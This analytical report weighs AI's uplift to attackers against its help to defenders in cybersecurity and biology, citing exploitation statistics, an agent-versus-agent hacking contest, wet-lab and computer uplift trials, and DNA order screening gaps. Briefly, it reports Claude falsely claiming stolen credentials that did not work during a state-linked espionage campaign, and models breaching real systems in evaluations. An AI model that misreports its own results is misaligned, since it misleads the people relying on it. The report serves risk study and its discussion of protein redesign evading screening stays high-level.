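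Approval also takes time, which defenders may not have. TechInformed reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the network. The fastest case took 27 seconds. An organization that needs an hour to approve a shutdown would usually be too late to prevent this. But fast automated attacks are older than today's AI. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) points to WannaCry, ransomware that spread by itself to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers.

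Much of the delay in defense comes from organizational constraints rather than from how well an agent performs. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) relays some of the NCSC's examples: getting money to replace an old server, finding a time when systems can be offline for patching, and getting approval for a firewall change when nobody is certain what it will break. A better model may help a technician write the request, but somebody still has to agree to it. Most companies also have to balance security against everything else they do, while attackers can concentrate on breaking in.

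### What defenders gain

Withers's history of the field is more encouraging for defenders. They have always had to protect many systems, while an attacker needs only one way in. On balance, AI has so far reduced this disadvantage by letting defenders monitor more activity than people could and respond to attacks in real time. Older security tools looked for the known "signatures" of malicious programs, but by 2018, up to 94% of the malicious programs discovered could change their own code. This made signatures less useful, and machine learning has since become indispensable for detecting such programs.

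Withers gives three reasons why this advantage might not last. One is the cost of running the best models. If a thorough AI search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 20,000 systems would pay $20 million to search them all, while an attacker could search just 20 of them for $20,000. Cheap automated tools largely avoided this problem because defenders could afford to run them everywhere.

Another reason is that AI may come to run whole attacks without human help. Sophisticated attacks have taken months of planning and thousands of hours of labor, which Withers thinks helps explain why cyberattacks played a relatively modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Automation would remove much of that work. Withers's last reason is that AI systems are still unreliable, and attackers who don't mind collateral damage lose less when those systems fail. Chismon made a similar argument a year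 later.

In its November annual report, the NCSC predicts that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders," because they own the network and can put sensors in it, change it and decide what counts as acceptable behavior (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The agency adds that keeping the advantage takes investment and disciplined adoption. This prediction is compatible with Chismon's post, which describes what defenders can safely automate now, while the annual report describes what they could achieve.

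The British government is already paying for some of this work. Project DROMOS, planned as a four-week pilot, went on to search live government networks and found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that will first focus on detecting and blocking attacks. The pilot's findings don't show whether the problems were fixed, and Cyber Shield's agents have not yet been shown to act safely on live systems at that scale.

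### Organizations with old systems and small staffs

Owning the network gives little advantage to an organization that rarely changes it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* uses the term "trailing-edge organizations" for those that depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. It cites a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks of release. About 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19% had given staff any security training in the previous year.

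Spending so little on security may have been a reasonable risk. Skilled attackers are scarce, partly because legitimate software jobs pay well and police sometimes catch criminals. Most poorly protected companies could therefore expect attackers to ignore them. Customers, rather than the company, also bear much of the harm when their data leaks. Companies tend to raise security spending sharply only after a successful attack.

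AI could end this protection without making any single attack more likely to work. Suppose an attack needs $10,000 of skilled labor and has a 5% chance of earning $100,000. The expected return is $5,000, so a criminal motivated only by money would not bother. If AI cuts the cost of labor to $2,000, the attack becomes worthwhile at the same 5% chance. The change would matter less to a large technology company that already faces constant attacks than to a small manufacturer that was not worth attacking before.

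Criminals can also turn patches into attacks by studying what the software maker changed. Greig (2026), in *Google*, describes a flaw in software from the company BeyondTrust, found by an outside firm's AI agent. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its public disclosure and five more groups within seven days. Most British businesses did not have a policy of patching within two weeks, and even that would have been too slow. The AI agent was used for defense, but once the flaw became public, organizations that did not install the fix immediately were in more danger.

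Poor basic security leaves openings for agents too. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap," including keeping systems that their makers no longer support. Organizations can fix many of these weaknesses without AI, and Chismon tells them to keep improving security in traditional ways instead of waiting for autonomous defense.

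### A contest between attacking and defending agents

*Cybersecurity AI* compares attack and defense more directly. The researchers ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking competitions. Each match had two teams, and each team had one agent to attack and one to defend, all using the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical computers with security flaws and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. The platform deducted points when a team's services stopped working.

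| Result | Teams out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other team's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender did both and no opponent got in | 7 | 15.2% |

If patching one flaw counts as success, 25 teams succeeded at defense and 13 at attack, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0193). But only 11 of those 25 teams also kept their services fully available. If success requires both, defenders did slightly worse than attackers, and the difference was not significant. When a successful defense also had to keep the opponent out, attackers did almost twice as well as defenders, but that difference was not significant either.

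The study is too small to show that the sides are equal under the stricter rules. If the true success rates were 28.3% and 15.2%, researchers would need more than 150 results for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The 46 results are also not fully independent, because both teams in a match had the same kind of computer and three of the 23 matches repeated an earlier setup. The defenders' lead in patching would not meet the 0.005 threshold that some researchers recommend.

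The contest supports Chismon's warning about defensive mistakes. Twelve of the 23 matches were draws. Of the other 11, only three were decided by captured "flags," hidden files that prove an intruder got in, while eight were decided by which team had better kept its own services running. The agents could often find something to repair but were much worse at repairing it without disruption.

Defending a company's network differs from this contest in ways that help each side. The defending agents had full administrator access to one computer, knew that it was vulnerable and needed nobody's permission to change it. Few corporate security teams have that much freedom, and they must protect many connected systems that they may not fully understand. The attacking agents had only 15 minutes and one possible target. Real intruders can spend weeks on a network or try thousands of others, and they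 don't start at the same moment as the defender.

The contest therefore measures how well agents act when nobody has to approve their actions, and leaves out the organizational delays in Chismon's argument. It also used a 2025 model that is now far behind the best. Newer models would probably be better at both attack and defense, but the study cannot show which would improve more. Alias Robotics, a company involved in the research, developed the software that ran the agents, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt such tools.

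### What has happened on real networks

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in a spying campaign. The group targeted about 30 organizations and got into a few. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues date the first documented autonomous cyberattack to September 2025, the month Anthropic detected this campaign. They say the attack turned a research capability into an operational threat.

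The campaign shows that attackers can delegate much of the work to an agent, but not that the agent made them more successful, because there was no comparison group of human spies attacking the same 30 organizations without AI. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Success is therefore harder for attackers to recognize than Chismon suggests, at least when they rely on the model's reports.

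Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports an October 2026 analysis by Talos, the research unit of the network equipment company Cisco. The number of published software flaws was up 105% on a year earlier, but additions to the US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, which lists flaws with evidence of use in attacks, were up only 37%. The gap was even larger for Microsoft's monthly updates. The company published 975 security advisories in September and 1,415 in October, compared with about 100 a month before June, but attackers had exploited only three of the September flaws and one of the October ones when Talos counted them.

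Google's figures show a steeper rise in exploitation. Greig reports that published flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and that attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average therefore rose by about 66%. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%. The counts may differ because they cover different flaws or periods, but exploitation clearly increased in both Google's and Talos's figures.

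There is less evidence that attackers in general have become faster. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) describes early exploitation in the first half of the year as "holding steady rather than accelerating," with roughly 200 flaws reaching its list of exploited vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication. The BeyondTrust case shows how fast attackers can be, but one case cannot show that the typical delay has shortened. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was, for now, helping people discover flaws more than exploit them.

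### Why attacks have not risen as fast as patches

Martin wrote in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. By early November, experts still had not seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found. This appears to support the outcome claim, that the two sides' gains cancel out.

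One possible explanation is that vendors are fixing many flaws before criminals learn about them, and large companies are installing the fixes quickly enough to limit the damage. But this cannot easily explain why organizations that rarely install patches have not suffered a much larger wave of attacks. If only about a third of businesses plan to install updates within two weeks, many of the others would be exposed when a record number of flaws need patching.

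Attackers may also have had little use for more flaws. Talos points out that they need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and can use the same one against many organizations. More than a third of the flaws attackers are actively exploiting date from 2025 or earlier. If labor or the ability to collect ransoms limits the number of attacks, doubling the supply of flaws will not double the damage. In that case, the apparent balance could disappear once AI takes over more of the attackers' other work.

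Delay is another plausible explanation. The US catalog adds a flaw only after evidence of exploitation, so flaws published in the fall may be added later. VulnCheck's 31-day count partly avoids this problem because it gives each flaw the same amount of time. It shows no acceleration, but it covers only the first half of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview arrived in April. Criminals may need longer to adopt new tools, and developers have at times kept their strongest models from the public.

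The newest models may also be considerably more useful to attackers than those available when these figures were collected. On December 1, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* told organizations to reassess their risk. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, even though the testers had not planted a flaw for them to find. The NCSC now advises organizations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to patch within hours. In November, Horne warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. His warning is a forecast, but given the new test result, a calm summer is not good evidence that attack and defense will stay balanced.

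Attacks may also have increased without anyone noticing. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before the software makers knew about them, but it cautions that its analysis covers only detected and disclosed cases. Spies try to avoid detection. Anthropic could detect the 2025 campaign because the attackers were using its model, but a developer has no record of what an intruder does with an open-weight model on private computers.

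Better detection can have the opposite effect and make attacks seem to rise faster than they have. VulnCheck links much of the increase in exploited flaws since 2024 to security companies assigning more CVE numbers to flaws in add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites. All these counts also measure flaws rather than victims, so a flaw counts once whether criminals use it against one company or 10,000.

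The existing figures therefore show little more than that known exploited flaws have not risen as steeply as published ones. Because many organizations still install fixes slowly, this gap seems more likely to reflect delay and limits on attackers' labor than a lasting balance between attack and defense. A better test would compare successful break-ins at organizations that patch quickly with those at similar organizations that patch slowly. If defenders are winning by fixing flaws, break-ins should fall mainly among the fast patchers. Break-ins should instead rise, mostly among the slow patchers, if attackers have only lacked the time to exploit more victims and AI reduces the work each attack takes.

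## What AI adds for beginners and for experts in biology

AI can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but in biology somebody usually still has to do physical work in a laboratory, so how much a model helps depends heavily on what its user can already do. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the skills that make Claude Fable 5 useful to a researcher developing a treatment could also help somebody develop a weapon. This supports the capability claim for biology. The uplift claim doesn't follow from it, because most people who develop treatments are trained scientists with laboratories, while much of the concern about weapons is about people who have neither training nor a laboratory.

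According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), experts from neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic skills. So far, researchers have measured beginners' gains much more carefully than experts'.

### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial, which took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone first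 had a four-hour lesson in using AI.

Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that model laboratory research on viruses. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence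 doesn't always support, as in this case.

The interval is wide because very few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. In a separate survey, biology experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) predicted 12% and 27%. The trial is good evidence against a success rate as high as 27% with these models, but it can't rule out the forecast that AI would roughly double the rate.

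Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest gain was in a task that 68.8% completed with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant (p = 0.025), though it would not meet the stricter 0.005 threshold. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate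 on 21 of them.

Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. A modest gain on individual tasks is still the most plausible reading, because the AI group was ahead at almost every step.

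### Beginners at a computer

AI helped beginners much more when the work was on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had science and programming backgrounds, and typically did one longer task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%.

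Zhang and colleagues describe beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Their accuracy was about three and a half times that of beginners without AI. In the laboratory trial, the task with the clearest gain had an odds ratio of about 1.8, so the computer study found a much larger effect on the same scale.

On three of the four tests with expert scores, beginners with AI did better than experts without it. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it. Experts without AI scored 22.2%. But experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while Zhang and colleagues designed the study to give beginners ample time. The comparison doesn't show that AI turned beginners into experts.

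The models often scored higher alone than beginners did with their help. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while beginners with AI averaged 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people sometimes relied too little on answers that were better than their own. If so, a beginner who copied the model's answers would have gained more than the average participant did, at least on written questions.

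Only one set of tasks showed no gain from AI. People scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the tasks were based on, and they think this removed much of AI's usual advantage in finding the right information. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because they also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

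### From a correct answer to a working experiment

Beginners probably gained more from AI on written tests at a computer than in the laboratory because a correct answer is all that a test requires. In the laboratory, the user still has to act on the answer, notice what has gone wrong and try again. Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used models from about the same period, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.

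Much of this depends on tacit skill, such as keeping steady hands or seeing that a sample looks wrong, which people learn through practice and demonstration and find hard to put into words. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a movement that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

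On the one task with enough successes to analyze, neither heavier use of the models nor uploading more images predicted who would succeed. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know which questions to ask or which answers to distrust. Better training in using AI might therefore have produced a larger gain.

Getting equipment and materials are further conversion steps, and the trial made both easier than usual. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and chose supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The AI group submitted its first requests sooner but was no more likely to request the right items. Outside the trial, a beginner would have to pay for a laboratory, set it up and combine the separate tasks into one project. In these respects, the trial overstates what a beginner could do alone.

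Tacit skill may sometimes be a weaker barrier than biologists assume. Hong and colleagues had expected the task that 55.3% of people completed without AI to be hard, because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor. Many beginners managed it with online resources and repeated attempts. The other central tasks proved much harder than expected, so how much of a barrier tacit skill poses depends on the task.

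### Tests of newer models

Newer models have exceeded the scores in the computer study. Claude Mythos 5.1 alone scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026), about twice what beginners with mid-2025 models scored. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that, on three of four knowledge tests, this OpenAI model beat every model SecureBio had tested before. In another SecureBio evaluation, an unreleased model outscored every expert on a written troubleshooting test. Beginners would probably get a higher share of correct answers from these models than the 17% in Zhang's study.

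Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the 2026 models. Studies of written tasks are easier to run at scale. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, for example, recruited 527 non-expert teams across four weapons domains, with internet access as the comparison. Hong and colleagues' trial is still the best evidence on beginners in the laboratory, but it tested models that are now more than a year old. They warn against using it as a worst-case estimate.

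Developers have instead asked more skilled people to plan harmful projects on paper. In April, Anthropic had more than a dozen experts rate Claude Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, which meant the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. Nobody gave it a 4, the rating for insights that few experts could provide.

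Anthropic also asked biologists with PhDs but no weapons expertise to work on similar scenarios. All their plans had critical shortcomings, whereas the experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. The experts got further with the same model, but they would probably have got further without it too, so this result doesn't show that they gained more from it.

Tests of later models produced similar results. In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic calls these teams "non-expert," although their biologists were far more qualified than the beginners in Hong's trial. In September, biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, and those who had tested both models rated it no higher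 than Mythos 5.

These ratings are weak evidence of marginal risk. Raters have to imagine how they would have done without the model. In April, Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with the tools available in 2023, not with other current models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique of the decision on Mythos 5.1, urges Anthropic to include more people in its human tests and to commission independent risk assessments.

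Developers have nevertheless acted as if the risk were substantial. OpenAI decided to treat its main reasoning model as having "High" biological and chemical capability, according to its *GPT-5 System Card*. Anthropic treats its recent models as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. This caution may be sensible because an error could cause great harm, but it is not a measurement of uplift.

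### What trained biologists gain

Another exercise with Mythos 5 tested a beneficial use. Anthropic paired each of six PhD biologists with a specialist in using AI and gave each pair 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Independent experts estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. At eight hours a day, that average is about 36 times as long as the pairs had, or about 18 times their combined working hours if the estimate was for one person working alone.

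Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than every specialist pair on both scientific quality and feasibility. In September, Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist pairs. The specialists scored slightly higher, though the graders could not reliably tell their submissions from the generalists'. Both exercises had too few teams to establish which kind of biologist does better, but together the results suggest that the model made up for much of the generalists' missing knowledge.

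The time savings are also uncertain because nobody did the exercise without AI. Seven of nine participants in the September exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but people can misjudge how they would have done without help. The graders judged written plans, so the exercise did not test whether any of the plans would protect a crop.

Other evidence shows what models can do rather than how much they help biologists. In bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data with computers, Claude Mythos Preview solved 82.6% of the problems that at least one of up to five experts had solved, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics*. Such work takes little effort to put to use because the user can run the analysis immediately.

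Laboratory evidence is scarcer. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) describes how OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio tested GPT-5's suggestions in a laboratory. The article presents this as a sign that AI can make research faster and cheaper, but notes that progress from AI has been slower in biology than in mathematics or physics because biology depends on laboratory work. No published randomized trial appears to have measured how much AI helps trained biologists with laboratory work.

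### Whether the comparison is fair

| Study | Who took part | Kind of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory tasks | 6.6% completed the central tasks without AI, 5.2% with it |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 beginners | Computer tasks | About 5% accuracy without AI, over 17% with it |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Six pairs, each with a PhD biologist | Written plans to protect a crop | 16 hours with AI; graders estimated 40–95 working days without it |
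| Anthropic, June 2026 | Five teams, each with a PhD biologist | Written plans to cause harm | Moderate to high reported uplift, but critical gaps in every plan |

AI helped enormously with the beneficial work in the first study and hardly at all with the harmful work in the third. But the third study also used more skilled people, a newer model and a written task, and any of these could explain the difference, whatever the users' intentions.

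The trials with beginners measure benefit as well as harm. Hong and colleagues chose laboratory skills that have both beneficial and harmful uses, so if AI adds little to what beginners can do in the laboratory, that applies equally to an honest student who wants to enter medical research.

The two exercises with Mythos 5 are much better matched, because both used teams that included PhD biologists and skilled AI users. Even so, they don't show that the model helps more with protection than with harm. The crop plans were scored for quality and feasibility, while the harmful plans were checked for critical gaps, which some of the crop plans might also have had. The harmful projects may also have been harder.

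A fairer trial would give AI to a random half of the beginners and a random half of the trained biologists, then have everyone do the same harmless laboratory work. It could measure how much AI helps people with different levels of skill without asking anyone to plan an attack. Researchers would still have to judge separately how closely the work resembled real beneficial and harmful projects.

### Whether experts gain more in both directions

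The developers' tests seem to conflict on whether beginners or experts gain more from AI. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview said it helped most where the user knew least, although one cautioned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. In Anthropic's chemistry tests of Mythos 5, users with more expertise got more capability out of the model. These findings can both be true if beginners gain more knowledge while experts turn more of what they gain into results. In the September tests, users who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors more often, while others carried them forward.

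Suppose a project succeeds only if the plan is sound and the laboratory work goes well, and that the two are independent. In this invented example, AI improves only the plan:

| User | Sound plan, without and with AI | Successful laboratory work | Whole project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 5% → 20% | 5% | 0.25% → 1% |
| Expert | 60% → 90% | 60% | 36% → 54% |

The beginner's chance of success quadruples but rises by less than one percentage point, while the expert's increases by only 50% but rises by 18 percentage points. For both beneficial and harmful projects, experts gain more in absolute terms because they can already do the laboratory work.

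*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for similar reasons that tests of beginners are a poor guide to the most serious risks. It says that uplift for experts matters more and will come first. The argument is persuasive for any one user, but total uplift also depends on how many people try. If 1,000 beginners and 20 experts attempted the project in the example, AI would add 7.5 successes among the beginners and 3.6 among the experts. Beginners matter less if most give up before reaching the laboratory.

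Forecasters also expect harm to grow more slowly than beginners' skill. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they predicted that if a repeat of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Risk would double in this way if a quarter of the present risk rose fivefold and the rest stayed the same, though the forecasters may have reasoned differently.

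Laboratory skill may become less of a limit if AI is combined with tools that automate laboratory work. Hong and colleagues note that their estimate does not cover this combination, and SecureBio already tests whether models can write code for laboratory robots. Automation would help beginners most with the manual work they now do badly. Experts would gain too, since a robot can repeat an experiment while they do something else.

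Trained biologists with beneficial aims can also order supplies openly, ask colleagues for help and repeat failed experiments without arousing suspicion. An equally trained person planning harm has to hide their purpose from coworkers and from suppliers, some of whom screen orders. But a new treatment has to go through clinical trials and win approval before it helps patients, so the beneficial user may gain more from AI and still take longer to produce a result.

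## Stopping a biological threat: DNA order screening and vaccines

Defenders against a biological threat may fall behind attackers even if AI speeds up design equally for both, because new treatments need trials and approval. The delay depends on the defense. Companies can update the software that checks DNA orders much as they patch other software, while a vaccine takes months to test and make.

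### A gap in the checks on DNA orders

Laboratories order custom synthetic DNA from suppliers for work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes how suppliers screen these orders. Software compares each ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags close matches for review. Suppliers also check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose is plausible. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* points out that a match alone does not prove bad intent, because legitimate research often needs sequences from dangerous pathogens.

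Researchers use AI protein design to develop medicines, but it can also redesign hazardous proteins. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, October 2025) reported that DNA order screening tools could not reliably detect these redesigned proteins.

Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft had described the problem in a first report two years earlier. According to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council told them at a workshop that they probably should not distribute the report. Horvitz says in Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* that they then aimed to work "quickly and quietly" with the people who could repair the tools. One of those people was Jake Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes screening software.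 The vendors had updated their tools by the time the *Science* paper came out.

*Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the updated tools caught, on average, 97% of the variants that the researchers thought more likely to work like the original proteins. The 3% they missed would not necessarily be harmful, since a protein that escapes detection can also fail to work.

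The team kept its most sensitive data and code out of the published paper. IBBIS, an international biosecurity nonprofit, stores this material in tiers by level of hazard, and its experts review each request for access. Other scientists can still check the work, but they have to identify themselves, get approval and sign an agreement.

This repair was much easier to put into use than a new medicine would be. One update to a screening tool covers every supplier that installs it and needs no trials on volunteers. The vendors also had paid staff, unlike many of the open-source projects that struggle with AI bug reports. The repair took at most two years, the time between the first report and publication.

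### Hazards that no database lists

The repair has held up reasonably well so far. A 2026 follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, gave four recently patched tools a harder test. Two passed without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. But the paper calls for new approaches to screening, because AI design will keep improving.

Recognizing a hazard that nobody has seen before is harder. In comments published by the Science Media Centre, one outside expert called predicting new hazardous proteins a significant future challenge. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for judging a sequence by what it would do as well as by what it resembles. This will probably require the same kind of AI that now threatens to undermine screening, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. If so, the capability claim holds for screening too.

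Screening has to catch hazardous orders without wrongly flagging harmless ones, which burdens honest customers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave tool developers a set of sequences without saying which were hazardous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool caught more than 95% of the hazardous sequences and classified more than 97% of all the sequences correctly. The test measured baseline performance, not performance on AI-designed sequences.

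Even a good screening tool can produce mostly false alarms, because nearly all orders are harmless. Suppose 10 of a supplier's 10,000 orders contain a hazardous sequence, and the tool catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag nine or ten hazardous orders and about 200 harmless ones. A supplier could catch more redesigned proteins by flagging weaker matches, but staff would have more harmless orders to review. Cost is already a major barrier to wider screening, though by one estimate, checking a customer's legitimacy costs only £0.95 per gene-length order.

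### Who has to screen orders

In 2024, no country legally required suppliers to screen DNA orders, according to *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which account for most of the world market, followed a voluntary screening protocol.

The United States went further on November 5, 2026, with a national policy described in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to use certified suppliers when buying synthetic DNA or the benchtop machines that make it. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and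 be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy is a condition of federal funding rather than a law, so companies, individuals and laboratories without federal money can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. A later administration can also revise it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays other doubts from a report in *Science*. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy covers new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and Drew Endy of Stanford University is unsure whether NIST will get enough money for the work.

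A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require all suppliers that sell DNA to US customers to screen orders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. A House bill introduced on August 31 was still in committee as of Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June in favor of mandatory screening. AI companies would bear little of the cost, so their support means less than that of American DNA manufacturers, whose leaders also signed. However, a universal rule would also help those manufacturers by stopping competitors from saving money on safety.

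Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have put forward their own guidance or legislation. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules may spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want American customers. That seems plausible for large exporters, but less so for companies that sell only in their home market.

Gaps in coverage matter more than the market shares suggest, because a bad actor needs only one willing supplier. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal for 2030 of having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. It also sets a goal of having 90% of suppliers correctly identify hazardous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% of suppliers screened and 90% of those did it well, 72% of all suppliers would be screening effectively.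 Another goal is to maintain enough uncertainty that a bad actor cannot easily tell which suppliers screen effectively.

### Why faster design barely shortens a vaccine's timeline

COVID-19 gave vaccine developers an unusually fast start. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The rest took most of a year:

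| Step | Date in 2020 | Days after the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Genome published | January 11 | 0 |
| Vaccine design settled | January 13 | 2 |
| First volunteer vaccinated | March 16 | 65 |
| Final-stage trial began | July 27 | 198 |
| Moderna applied for US authorization | November 30 | 324 |
| US authorization | December 18 | 342 |

If AI had cut the design time to zero, authorization would have come on day 340 instead of day 342, a saving of 0.6%. Halving the time between the start of the final-stage trial and authorization would have saved 72 days.

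Much of the trial was spent waiting. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and US regulators wanted at least half of them to have two months of follow-up after the second dose. Together these two periods take about three months, and better software can't shorten them. The researchers also had to wait until enough volunteers had caught the virus to compare the vaccinated group with the placebo group.

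Production and delivery took longer still, even though manufacturers began making doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. By the end of 2021, about 58% of the world's population had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine, but under 10% of people in low-income countries had.

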